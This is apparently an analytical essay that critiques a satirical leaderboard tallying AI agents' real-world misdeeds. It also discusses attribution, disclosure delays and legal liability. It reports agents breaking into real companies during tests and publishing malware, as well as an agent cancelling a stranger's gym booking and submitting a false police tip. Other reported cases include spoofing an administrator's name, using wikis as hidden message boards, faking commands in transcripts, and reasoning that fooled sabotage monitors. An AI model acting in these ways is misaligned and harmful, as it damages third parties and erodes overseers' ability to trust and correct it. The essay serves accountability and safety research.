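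Counting by episode requires deciding which incidents share an origin. The three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, OpenAI's website incident and Meta's one case all happened in tests by Irregular, and OpenAI says Irregular told it about related incidents at other labs "from the same testing environment". If that environment is the common origin, the 17 points on the site come from four episodes: Hugging Face, AISI, Irregular and the gym. This is the right unit for someone who wants to know how many failures there were in setting up and supervising the agents. It is less useful to someone interested in the models, because a model that broke into three companies gets no more points than one that broke into a single company.

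The last line of the table can't be extended to everything. Hugging Face's 17,600 actions would swamp every other number if they went into OpenAI's column, but they can't be meaningfully added to the actions in AISI's catalogue. An action in a forensic log is a single step, while one in AISI's catalogue can be a whole email campaign.

Other people who counted at the time got very different totals without disagreeing about the facts. On 6 August, Onyx Digital Intelligence's anonymous blog post *The evaluations were never sealed* (2026) counted seven disclosed incidents across four organisations. Felony Bench gives 16 points for what seem to be the same events. IST, also writing on 6 August, discussed three incidents, which account for 14 of Felony Bench's points. None of these figures is wrong, but readers need to know what unit each one counts to interpret it.

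The tie between Anthropic and OpenAI therefore depends on how episodes are counted, and so would any lead that one of them had on a different count. Meta ranks last of the three whichever unit is used. But that ranking reflects only what was public by 21 August, and one more disclosure from Meta could change it.

### A gym booking scores the same as Hugging Face

Every point on Felony Bench has the same weight. Anthropic got 1 point for an agent that cancelled other people's gym places, and OpenAI also got 1 point for several hundred agents that got into Hugging Face's production systems. These incidents are not equally serious, and the site's creator presumably doesn't think they are.

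Failed attempts also score the same as successes. All 6 points from the AISI test are for actions in an episode where the most serious attempts failed. One of OpenAI's points is for the server that apparently nobody contacted. It is hard to see how this affected a third party, which the site requires for an item to count. Anthropic's 4 points include one for an item with the same description.

I think it is reasonable to count failed attacks, because whether an attack succeeds depends partly on the victim. If a vigilant maintainer catches an agent trying to deceive him, that doesn't reflect well on the agent. The attempt is what matters most to anyone interested in what models are inclined to do. But a tally that counts failed attempts has to count them for everyone.

 

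OpenAI's technical report says the agents in the Hugging Face episode attempted a variety of other attacks that failed, and Felony Bench gives no points for those. It does count failed attempts from the AISI test, which a government institute catalogued one by one, but not those that the available accounts mention only in passing.

Weighting the points by severity would help, but people would first have to agree on what makes an incident severe. The Hugging Face incident did by far the most damage. The attack in the AISI case failed, but IST still judged that case the most concerning of those it analysed because an agent had combined deception and manipulation of real people with technical skill. Which of the two ranked higher would therefore depend on whether the scale measured damage or conduct.

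### Are any of these felonies?

In American law, a felony is a crime that carries more than a year in prison. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking, a prosecutor generally has to show that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond the access they had, and that something further followed, such as obtaining information or causing damage. The simplest version of the offence is a misdemeanour, but it becomes a felony if, for example, the person did it for financial gain or the information was worth more than $5,000. The Act also covers attempts, so the failures in the AISI test would not be exempt just because they failed. British law similarly requires that the person knew the access was unauthorised.

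The obvious difficulty in a prosecution is intent. A court can't convict a language model, so a prosecutor would need a case against a person or company, and both OpenAI and AISI say they meant the agents to attack only simulated systems. Schneier nevertheless asked on 3 August why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Act, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab".

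In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he had planned and disabled thousands of computers. A jury convicted him in 1990, and an appeal court then held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage. The ruling gives Schneier's comparison only limited support, because Morris wanted his program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI says it had tried to keep its agents away from them.

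A prosecutor might reply that OpenAI had warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. But ignoring a warning is different from intending a break-in, and a court would have to decide whether ignoring it was enough.

No court had done so when the site awarded its points. By 6 August, as IST reported, a group of state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records and a House subcommittee had asked the company for a briefing, but these are inquiries, not charges or findings.

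The site's labels are also inconsistent. The column heading is "Felonies", a line under the chart describes the scores as a "count of illegal activity", and the page's description for search engines refers to "questionable decisions made by AI agents". The last is the most accurate. "Felony" works well as a joke, but people quoting the score should not present it as a factual claim.

### The case for a crude rule

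Felony Bench's main strength is that anyone can check it. The table has eight rows, each with a short description and at least one link, so a reader who disagrees with a score can find the row responsible and recalculate it. The flat count also makes it clear that no one has weighted the incidents. A weighted score would be harder to check, because someone would have to decide how much the gym booking incident should count relative to the Hugging Face one, and most readers couldn't tell whether the answer was sensible.

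This is a good defence of a crude rule, but the rule also has to be the same in every row. On Felony Bench, a point can stand for a company, an account on a service, a kind of action or an entire breach. If every point stood for a kind of action, Anthropic would have 6 and OpenAI 3 or 4, depending on whether the break-in at Hugging Face is a different kind from the compromise of an account.

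## Who is responsible for what an agent did?

Felony Bench assigns each point to the company that trained the model. Up to seven parties can contribute to the event behind a point: the model's developer, whoever wrote the task, whoever built the agent's environment, whoever switched off the safeguards, the user, the makers of the software around the model, and the organisation whose vulnerable system was broken into. One party often has several of these roles. OpenAI had most of them in the Hugging Face attack, but Anthropic only supplied the model in the Australian gym booking.

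| Events | Who set the task | Who ran the environment | Safeguards | Charged in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI, using the benchmark ExploitGym | OpenAI | OpenAI left them off | OpenAI |
| AISI test | AISI | AISI | AISI switched off the cyber classifiers | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Irregular's tests | Irregular, with a prompt from Anthropic in Anthropic's case | Irregular | Off for Anthropic's models, reduced for OpenAI's | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta |
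| Gym booking | The user | The user, with open-source software | Presumably Anthropic's usual ones | Anthropic |

Responsibility is hardest to assign for Irregular's tests, and they affect the ranking a lot. They account for 5 of the 17 points in the August table. Without them, Anthropic would have 5 points, OpenAI 7 and Meta 0.

### One invented company name

*Addressing Recent Incidents*, the 14 August postmortem by the Tel Aviv company Irregular, says that testing a model typically involves thousands of simulations and takes 48 to 72 hours. Most of the postmortem is about one scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company access sensitive data in a production database.

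Irregular's engineers made up a name for the company. They normally check that an invented name doesn't belong to a real business, but this time they missed a little-known website at a matching domain. The agents' instructions gave the name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. Nearly all the agents attacked the simulation, but in a handful of runs they targeted the real website, which they could reach because the environment had an internet connection it wasn't supposed to have. Some of those agents obtained credentials and got into a production database.

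OpenAI learned of its case from Irregular on 29 July. According to OpenAI, its models were given a capture-the-flag exercise and told they had no internet access. One mistook a real website for its target and exploited what seems to have been a basic vulnerability, then found credentials for the site and used them there. When OpenAI published its account on 4 August, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol in the same post's section on the AISI test, but didn't say which model had broken into the website.

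The Meta case became public the next day through the press. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta, which had learned of the break-in from Irregular, then confirmed that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service, and promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, points out that Meta's statement named neither the model nor the victim. The name Muse Spark 1.1 therefore comes from unnamed sources, although several later accounts attribute it to Meta.

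It is also unclear how much damage the model did. The OECD's monitor has two conflicting entries for the event. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) treats the changes to the company's systems as harm to property, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says no damage occurred.

The three break-ins by Google's Gemini, which Google confirmed in September, began with the same kind of mix-up. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that in one case Gemini guessed a password at a real company with the fictional company's name. In the other two, it searched the web for that name, found other companies' credentials in public repositories and used them.

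Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a model that broke into a real organisation because of an invented name. It was probably the same organisation each time, since Irregular says that different models targeted the same domain. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* also cites a person familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI's breach happened in the same evaluation as Anthropic's. Irregular told reporters that Meta's case was the same issue. If Meta's model also went to that website, the eight break-ins from Irregular's tests had only about five victims, because four of the break-ins were at the same website.

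### A postmortem without a total

Irregular said all the disclosures after Anthropic's had the same cause and were "not materially separate incidents". It said the problem arose in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and was hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks anyway. It had disabled the evaluation and was expanding its manual review. It didn't say how many incidents there had been.

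Security experts criticised Irregular's postmortem. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that separate incidents can share a root cause. He also found that the postmortem gives three different explanations for the name mix-up: human oversight, a domain too obscure to find, and the possibility that someone registers a matching domain after the test is designed. Irregular proposes to recheck names before each run, but Woodward thinks this would directly fix only the last problem. However, a second check might also catch a domain that the first one missed. Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec thought a testing company should have solved the log problem before offering its services.

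One of The Record's criticisms is wrong. It says the post doesn't mention whether the affected third parties had been told, but Irregular says twice that they had.

Woodward's main point is right, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) supports it. The report describes three different fictional scenarios. One was the name mix-up. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. In the third, a research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. Irregular's single scenario may explain what OpenAI and Meta disclosed later, but it doesn't explain the last two incidents. Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) describes the reasoning as counting a single cause rather than the several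 incidents that resulted from it.

Irregular also said it had timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google did not comment until five weeks after the post, although Irregular says it told the developers about the breaches in late July. Irregular may not have been free to name Google, but it could have published the number of break-ins without naming anyone. Readers would have seen that the public cases didn't add up to the total. AISI had published that kind of figure about its own failure ten days earlier.

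### Four developers and one bad connection

If Irregular had cut off the internet connection, none of these break-ins would have happened. Because they share this cause, they are not independent evidence about four developers' models. A developer that had never used Irregular could not have received any of these points, however reckless its models were.

Irregular goes further and says the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour, because the website lacked common security measures and most frontier models found it easy to exploit. This is convincing about capabilities but less so about behaviour, because the website's weakness explains how an agent got in but not why it went there. Irregular itself says that nobody had instructed the agents to leave the simulation, and that in the vast majority of runs they didn't.

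There is still a case for counting the break-ins against the developers, because they chose the tester and some of them made decisions that contributed. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had no internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. It also admits that it and Irregular could have checked the connection and reviewed the logs more thoroughly. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, and Irregular learned of the incidents from Anthropic on 27 July.

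Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which takes on the repairs without accepting all the blame. It describes the incidents as closer to a "harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software around a model) than to a failure to align the model with what people want. Meta assigned itself less responsibility. The Next Web (2026) noted that Meta's wording divides responsibility between the tester and the model. Meta said that Irregular, which it uses for testing, made an error and that the model exploited a vulnerability, but it attributed no mistake to itself.

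US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) did not accept this. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg on 7 August, she called misconfigurations with testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". She asked who at Meta can approve running a model with fewer refusals, whether staff had watched the tests in real time, and whether the design of the tests had encouraged the behaviour. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, said she was taken aback that the three developers that had disclosed incidents by then hadn't monitored their agents in real time.

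Irregular's share of the blame for the connection depends on what it had agreed with its customers. OpenAI and Meta call the connection a misconfiguration, which would make it Irregular's mistake. Anthropic uses that word too, but also describes a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", which suggests that the two companies had different ideas about the setup. Irregular says the access was unintentional, but adds that realistic tests sometimes need internet access and promises a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with its customers. None of the accounts reproduces what the two sides had agreed.

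It is fair to hold a developer responsible for these break-ins, because it chose the tester, supplied the model and can insist on better controls next time, while the victims had no say. That responsibility is a reason to demand repairs, but it doesn't make the points a comparison of models. Meta's whole score on the August table comes from Irregular's faulty environment, and so would Google's 3 points.

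### A gym class with no tester

The Australian gym booking happened in everyday use, with no test or faulty sandbox involved. A man who gave only his first name, Andrew, asked his personal AI assistant, which used the OpenClaw framework and ran on Claude, to get him into a popular morning class. The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, which draws on a report by ABC News in Australia, says that within minutes the agent had found a way to book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed.

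Andrew then mentioned that he was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week. The agent removed the person at the top, which moved Andrew up to third. It told him it had been testing whether the booking software would let one customer cancel another's reservation, and that the cancellation had gone through. He told it to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't, so he had it write an email warning the software company about the flaw.

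Reports differ on what the user asked for. In The Indian Express' version, he asked whether it was possible to move up the list, but in Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asked the agent to move him up. The difference affects how responsible he was. If he only asked a question, the agent acted without instruction, whereas if he asked to be moved up, it chose an illegitimate way to do so. In both versions, he did not tell it to remove anyone. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber security agency, noted that he had not explicitly approved the action and used the case to warn about agents that take shortcuts.

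Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* questions how the user could have been more careful, since few people would think to forbid hacking when they book a gym class. That is fair for his first request, but by the second, the agent had already told him that it had got round the gym's booking limit. He also works for a company that sells AI products, so he had more warning than most users would. He still had little reason to expect that a stranger would lose a place.

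The reports don't give the version of Claude, which is a serious gap because the name covers models ranging from small, cheap ones to Mythos 5. According to the Indian Express, the agent probably reached the model through a paid programming interface or Anthropic's command-line tool. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class*. OpenClaw also played a part, since it connected the model to the tools it used, but Felony Bench has no bar for OpenClaw. The OECD monitor's entry, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), also names Claude but not OpenClaw in its heading.

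Anthropic said of its July incidents that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. Those safeguards were presumably active when the agent cancelled the gym reservation, but they didn't prevent it. Anthropic's claim could still be true, because cancelling a reservation looks far less like a cyberattack than stealing credentials does, and a classifier for hacking could easily miss it. But the developer has fewer excuses than in the Irregular cases, because nobody had told the agent that the gym was imaginary or asked it to attack anything. This makes the most trivial incident in the table one of the more useful for judging how a released model behaves, though it's only one case and the model version is unknown.

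The gym's software is also partly at fault, because it didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. Experts quoted in Gulf News' *Who is responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* say that current law gives limited guidance on how to divide responsibility among the user, the software developer, the model provider and the operator of a weak system.

### How do investigators know whose agent it was?

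In a test, someone usually has a transcript of what the agent did. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching its own transcripts, and Irregular could notify the other developers because it knew whose models it was running. The research firm Forrester says security teams need a record of the model, its prompt and goal, the tools and credentials it used, its intermediate decisions, the network paths it took and its external effects. Such a record makes it fairly easy to identify the developer.

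A victim normally has much less evidence: the times of the requests, the network addresses they came from, the accounts involved and any text the agent left behind. The addresses can be misleading, as in the Hugging Face attack, where the traffic led back to the endpoint a Modal customer had left open and not directly to OpenAI. The gym would probably have had even less evidence. Its logs may have shown only a customer account cancelling reservations, and the public knows an agent was responsible because Andrew told a journalist.

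Names can also mislead. On 26 May, the agents that used a German wiki as a message board began signing some of their edits with a version of an administrator's name. According to Moody, they replaced one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one, so that the account seemed to belong to the administrator.

Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, attributed the wiki activity to OpenAI. The thousands of messages about a shared benchmark are good evidence that the writers were AI agents with a common set of tasks, but other developers' agents also do web research, so the messages don't show whose agents wrote them. The dates help a little, since the first test edits on the German wiki were on 11 May and similar edits to Wikipedia's sandbox pages, where people practise editing, began on 12 May. Willison's best guess is that the same agents, or a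 similar group, made most of both sets of edits.

The strongest outside support is the Wikimedia Foundation's finding about its own sites, because the foundation didn't have to rely on the researchers' data. But it began looking after the researchers had published, and it focused on agents operated by OpenAI. Such a search can confirm a suspicion about OpenAI but is much less likely to find another developer's agents. If other investigators do the same, tallies will have more entries for OpenAI partly because people already suspect it.

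Three of the same four researchers, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, made the RubyGems attribution, so the RubyGems and wiki reports shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. If they misidentified OpenAI's agents in one report, they could easily have repeated the mistake in the other. The RubyGems attack overlapped in time with the wiki activity, which fits a common source but doesn't prove one. Investigators don't attribute every attack to OpenAI, and Transluce was cautious about the Library and Archives Canada attacks.

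Attribution gets harder when agents from different developers affect one another, as when GPT-5.6 Sol, in the AISI test, reused the GitHub token that another agent had left in public. That agent was presumably Anthropic's Mythos 5, since AISI catalogued unsanctioned actions by only those two models. OpenAI's model was responsible for using the token, but it couldn't have done so if the other agent hadn't exposed it. A tally by developer can count the incident against OpenAI or against both companies, but it can't show that one agent's mistake depended on the other's.

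Even transcripts aren't completely reliable. Moody reports that in about 7% of the transcripts the METR and Redwood investigators had from the Hugging Face episode, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. The examples they found were small and fairly obvious tests. More extensive faking would have been harder to detect, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, says it is tough to rule out.

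## Which incidents reach the record, and which do not?

At least two of the three companies in Anthropic's July disclosure didn't know they had been broken into until Anthropic told them. On 30 July, Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. If Anthropic hadn't searched its own transcripts, the three break-ins would probably have stayed out of every public record, and it would have had 5 points on Felony Bench in August instead of 8.

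An event gets into a record only if someone detects it, recognises that an AI agent was behind it and makes it public, and the record's keeper then notices it. Many events are missed at one of these steps. On 21 August, when the site had 17 points, the public did not yet know that Gemini had broken into three companies, that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems and entered the Medicare portal, or that Claude had sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police.

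### Anthropic searches its transcripts

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, and had found all three incidents by the next day. Anthropic (2026) explained in a follow-up report on 9 September that it could work that fast partly because it relied on an agentic search, in which AI agents decide what to look at. The agents missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, so the search was less thorough than the figure of 141,006 runs suggests.

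Anthropic found the missing set in August while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. It contained a fourth break-in that the company's own hurried search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken in during January 2026, after being unable to abort its task. The earliest known break-in is therefore from January rather than April, and Anthropic took at least six months to find it.

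Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which runs its cyber evaluations, along with many evaluations unrelated to hacking and logs from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that had signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

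This search is far better evidence than the July one, but it could still have missed incidents. Anthropic says the transcripts came from its own testing and training and doesn't mention customers' conversations, so the search probably didn't cover events like the Australian gym booking. Claude also never reviewed the 98% of those transcripts that the first scan did not select.

Claude may also have misjudged some of what it did see. Anthropic separately tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the incident that worries Anthropic most, in which Mythos 5 published malware, because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as a simulation. The large search did find that incident, but it can't be tested on cases that nobody knows about.

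The search also had a threshold for seriousness, and the false police tip probably fell below it. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip on 18 July, but Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, almost three weeks after publishing the results of the large search. The discovery doesn't contradict those results, since a false tip is much less serious than a break-in. But the search method may also have been poorly suited to this kind of case. According to *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), a Japanese news report from ITmedia, the review first concentrated on cyber evaluations with the internet switched off and later moved on to tests that use real websites. In those tests, a web address in the transcript isn't a warning sign, because the agent is allowed to visit the site.

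### Spam, malware and an outage

Some victims noticed a problem without knowing that an AI agent had caused it. The security systems of PyPI, the public registry for Python software, removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, presumably treating it like the malware that people regularly upload there. The volunteer who maintained the German wiki first noticed spam on 2 June, according to Business Today (2026), but the public only learned three months later that the spam was messages between agents.

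A false tip submitted by Anthropic's Claude was in the Philadelphia police's files for 81 days. Their website had marked it as spam, and they found it only when Anthropic told them to look, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). A spam filter lets people ignore what it catches, so an effective filter makes it less likely that anyone will find out an agent was responsible.

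These cases suggest that failed and minor attempts are especially likely to be missing from the records. Websites constantly receive spam and clumsy attacks, and few people investigate those that do no damage. The failed and minor attempts in the tallies come mostly from tests, where somebody had a transcript and read it.

### Google waits for a phone call

Google knew in July that Gemini had broken into three companies, but confirmed it only after the *Wall Street Journal* contacted it in September, according to Willison, who quotes the newspaper's report. In the meantime, Felony Bench's tally for Google was 0. Google said the break-ins didn't warrant public disclosure because Gemini had not harmed the companies and had stopped as soon as it identified them as real.

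Stopping counts in Gemini's favour, but Anthropic's internal research model also stopped when it realised it had broken into a real company. Anthropic disclosed that incident and got a point against it. From 30 July to 18 September, similar behaviour counted against Anthropic but not Google.

Harm is also a poor test of what to publish. AISI found no harm from any of the 19 actions it reported, so on Google's reasoning it could have published none of them, including one in which an agent invented people to deceive a volunteer. A developer judging its own model has an interest in finding no harm, and the public has only Google's word that Gemini stopped immediately.

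### How outsiders found OpenAI's agents

The public learned about the wiki activity from four researchers with no connection to OpenAI. *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*, an Outlook Business article citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI officials had known about the case for weeks before it became public in early September.

Fortune (2026) noted on 7 September that OpenAI did not say in its reply what it had known or when. The company described the wiki activity as a kind of misalignment, meaning a failure to follow human intentions, that it had already disclosed. It also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing unintended model behaviour. Another example of a known problem may not add much for misalignment researchers, but it is still a new entry in a record of events because it has a new victim. OpenAI had also published an account of the Hugging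 Face attack in July without such a standard.

The agents were meant to have read-only access to the web. Willison thinks OpenAI's sandbox relied on the assumption that a request to view a page could never change it, which is untrue of some very old wiki software. If he is right, OpenAI's own controls may have treated the edits as ordinary reading, even though anyone could see them on the wiki.

Other people then found agent activity on more sites. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that agents had made close to 30 edits to one of them, a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. On simple text-sharing sites, investigators found more than 100 messages in which agents worked together on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University had recorded the agents' queries in a log that anyone could read. The investigators who spoke to Reuters gave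 different totals for the affected sites, all above 10, and Reuters couldn't verify every claim.

Three of the four wiki researchers later reported the attack on RubyGems. Their report came out in mid-September, about four months after the attack, and its title calls the attack "undisclosed".

The Wikimedia Foundation searched its own systems after these reports and published its findings in *OpenAI "rogue" agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026). Nearly all the edits it found were tests on practice pages, but a few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation considers those potentially malicious. It also found millions of automated requests for data, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May, five months before it published the findings. OpenAI said it was reviewing the activity with the foundation but had not verified any link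 to the outage, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*.

The foundation has security teams, and it still complained about how much effort the investigation took. The teacher with the chemistry wiki presumably has no such team, but the wiki's edit history is public, so outsiders could investigate instead. A small company with a private database has neither a security team nor a public edit history, and it may never find out about a break-in unless the developer tells it. Outside investigators are therefore likely to find agents that write on public pages, and much less likely to find those that get into private databases.

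### From the event to the announcement

Even when a developer tells the victim, it can take months. The Australian public learned about the Medicare case 98 days after OpenAI's agent entered the statistics portal. A ZeroHedge article on Freedom Bunker (2026) says OpenAI informed the Australians on 10 September, 84 days after the entry. The article is openly hostile to the AI companies, so an official statement would be better evidence for that date. The article's table also gives no date for OpenAI's own discovery, so readers can't tell how much of the delay was slow detection and how much was slow disclosure.

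Detection was probably part of the problem. Willison quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer as saying in October that the company had since added monitoring that lets staff intervene at once and stop training if a model uses the internet in ways it shouldn't. Staff presumably couldn't do this reliably in June.

The dates of the false police tip are better documented because both Anthropic and the police published them. According to the police statement in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the company notified the police on 7 October. Anthropic's report dates the notice to 8 October. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) suggests that the company first contacted the police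 on the 7th and met them on the 8th, which would explain the difference.

Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another 9 to report it, so most of the delay came from slow detection. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and published their statement before Anthropic's report came out on 9 October.

*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, from The Pulse of NH, quotes the report as saying that Haiku's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but did not rule out submitting forms. In the tip, Haiku wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text, not trying to deceive anyone.

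The visa forms are harder to date, because neither Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* nor ITmedia's article gives dates for them. Anthropic's report describes models that submitted real government forms but doesn't name the website, which the New York Times' sources identified as the State Department's. The Search Engine Journal article describes two kinds of mistake that could have led to the submissions. An unreleased research model submitted a real form when its practice copy failed to load or when it had closed the copy by accident, and Haiku 4.5 several times pressed the final button because it expected another confirmation page. Anthropic says it notified every agency involved and is keeping most names confidential at the organisations' request. That is reasonable when a victim's system may still be vulnerable, but it makes the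 cases hard for outsiders to count.

| Case | Happened | Developer found it | Victim heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Anthropic's three other break-ins | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Google's three break-ins | May | By July | By 14 August, according to Irregular | 18 September |
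| Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September | 24 September |
| Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | By 21 July | Found it itself | 16 July |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

The public learned of the Hugging Face attack within days because the victim detected it and disclosed it without waiting for OpenAI. In every other row, the public had to wait for the developer, a newspaper or a government to disclose the incident, and the incidents came out in an order that has little to do with when they happened.

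### Published but not counted

Publication doesn't guarantee an entry either. Anthropic disclosed the January break-in on 9 September, in a long report mostly about the three earlier cases, but Willison has no post about the break-in under his tag. He may have been busy with the wiki and RubyGems reports, which came out within days of Anthropic's.

A record that depends on news coverage will tend to favour strange incidents over more serious ones. Anthropic's October report described a case that seems to fit Felony Bench's rule at least as well as the police tip. Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run commands there. This was more serious than the murder tip, in which Haiku 4.5 posed as a witness but only filled in a form on the police website. Most headlines were still about the tip, and Willison's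 only post on the report is about the visa forms.

### Does a ranking punish developers that look?

A developer that searches its logs and publishes what it finds raises its own score. Anthropic tied for the worst score in August with 8 points, 3 of which came directly from its own search. That search probably led to points for other developers as well, because Irregular told OpenAI about OpenAI's case two days after hearing from Anthropic. Meta and Google also had cases in Irregular's tests, so the search seems to have exposed a fault that affected four developers.

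Anthropic said in October that it would keep reviewing transcripts and report further cases, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. If the tallies count those cases, Anthropic's score will rise even if its models behave better. A rival could keep a low score by not looking for incidents, or by adopting Google's view that a harmless break-in isn't worth announcing.

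However, one company's disclosure can lead others to look for incidents of their own. Anthropic says it started its review in response to OpenAI's announcement, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gives the same sequence of events. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing and urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. OpenAI's announcement therefore helped the public learn about break-ins at several companies that had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

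This is good evidence that one developer's disclosure prompts others, but it doesn't show that ranking developers won't discourage disclosure. Hugging Face had already published the attack, so OpenAI wasn't free to keep it secret. Anthropic began its review when there was only one major case to count, so it couldn't have been reacting to a comparison between developers. Its September and October reports are more relevant, because Anthropic published them when it was already tied for the highest score.

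A satirical website is probably a minor worry for these companies next to the bad headlines and legal trouble that disclosure can bring. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, a case the company calls "completely without merit". Freedom Bunker pointed out that Anthropic's October report came shortly before its planned stock-market listing. Keeping quiet is risky too, but that risk only matters to a company that expects someone to find out. Google ended up with a story about both three break-ins and its silence about them.

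### What does a zero mean?

A 0 on Felony Bench can mean that a developer's agents affected no outsiders, that they did but nobody noticed, or that the developer knew and didn't disclose it. In August, Google had a 0 because it hadn't disclosed what it knew. The site doesn't record whether developers have searched their logs, so readers can't tell which explanation applies to a developer that has published no review, and should treat its 0 as missing information rather than a good result.

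Moonshot's count of 0 is even harder to interpret. Its Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so other people can run it on their own computers and keep the transcripts there, where Moonshot can't search them. If a Kimi agent run this way broke into a company, the victim, the user or an outside investigator would have to discover it.

A report of zero incidents is more useful when the publisher says which tests it searched and what it was looking for. For example, Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August) that it ran automated monitors over recent internal evaluations of models it had not yet released. In the evaluations that used its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach something it shouldn't. It did find that models had made use of badly configured sandboxes, though without compromising any outside system. Readers still have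 to trust Anthropic's account of what it found.

### Pilots, vaccines and the same warning

Aviation and medicine have dealt with this problem for decades. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send in confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses. NASA warns that the number of reports about a problem can't show how common it is, because people choose whether to report. The number shows only that the problem happened at least that often.

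American health agencies collect reports of health problems after vaccination in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. Anyone can submit one, and nobody has to show that the vaccine caused the problem. The agencies caution that the number of reports alone can't establish whether a side effect exists, how often it occurs or how severe it is. The Food and Drug Administration also warns against using its reports on drugs to estimate how often a reaction occurs. People report more when a product is in the news, so reports can increase even if the problem hasn't become more common.

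Confirmed break-ins are like the aviation reports because they set a minimum for what agents have done. Wikimedia's partial outage is more like a vaccine report. It happened in the same month as heavy traffic from agents, so it is reasonable to suspect a link, but the timing doesn't prove that the traffic caused the outage. Publicity affects what gets found here too, since Wikimedia went looking for OpenAI's agents after other people had found them elsewhere.

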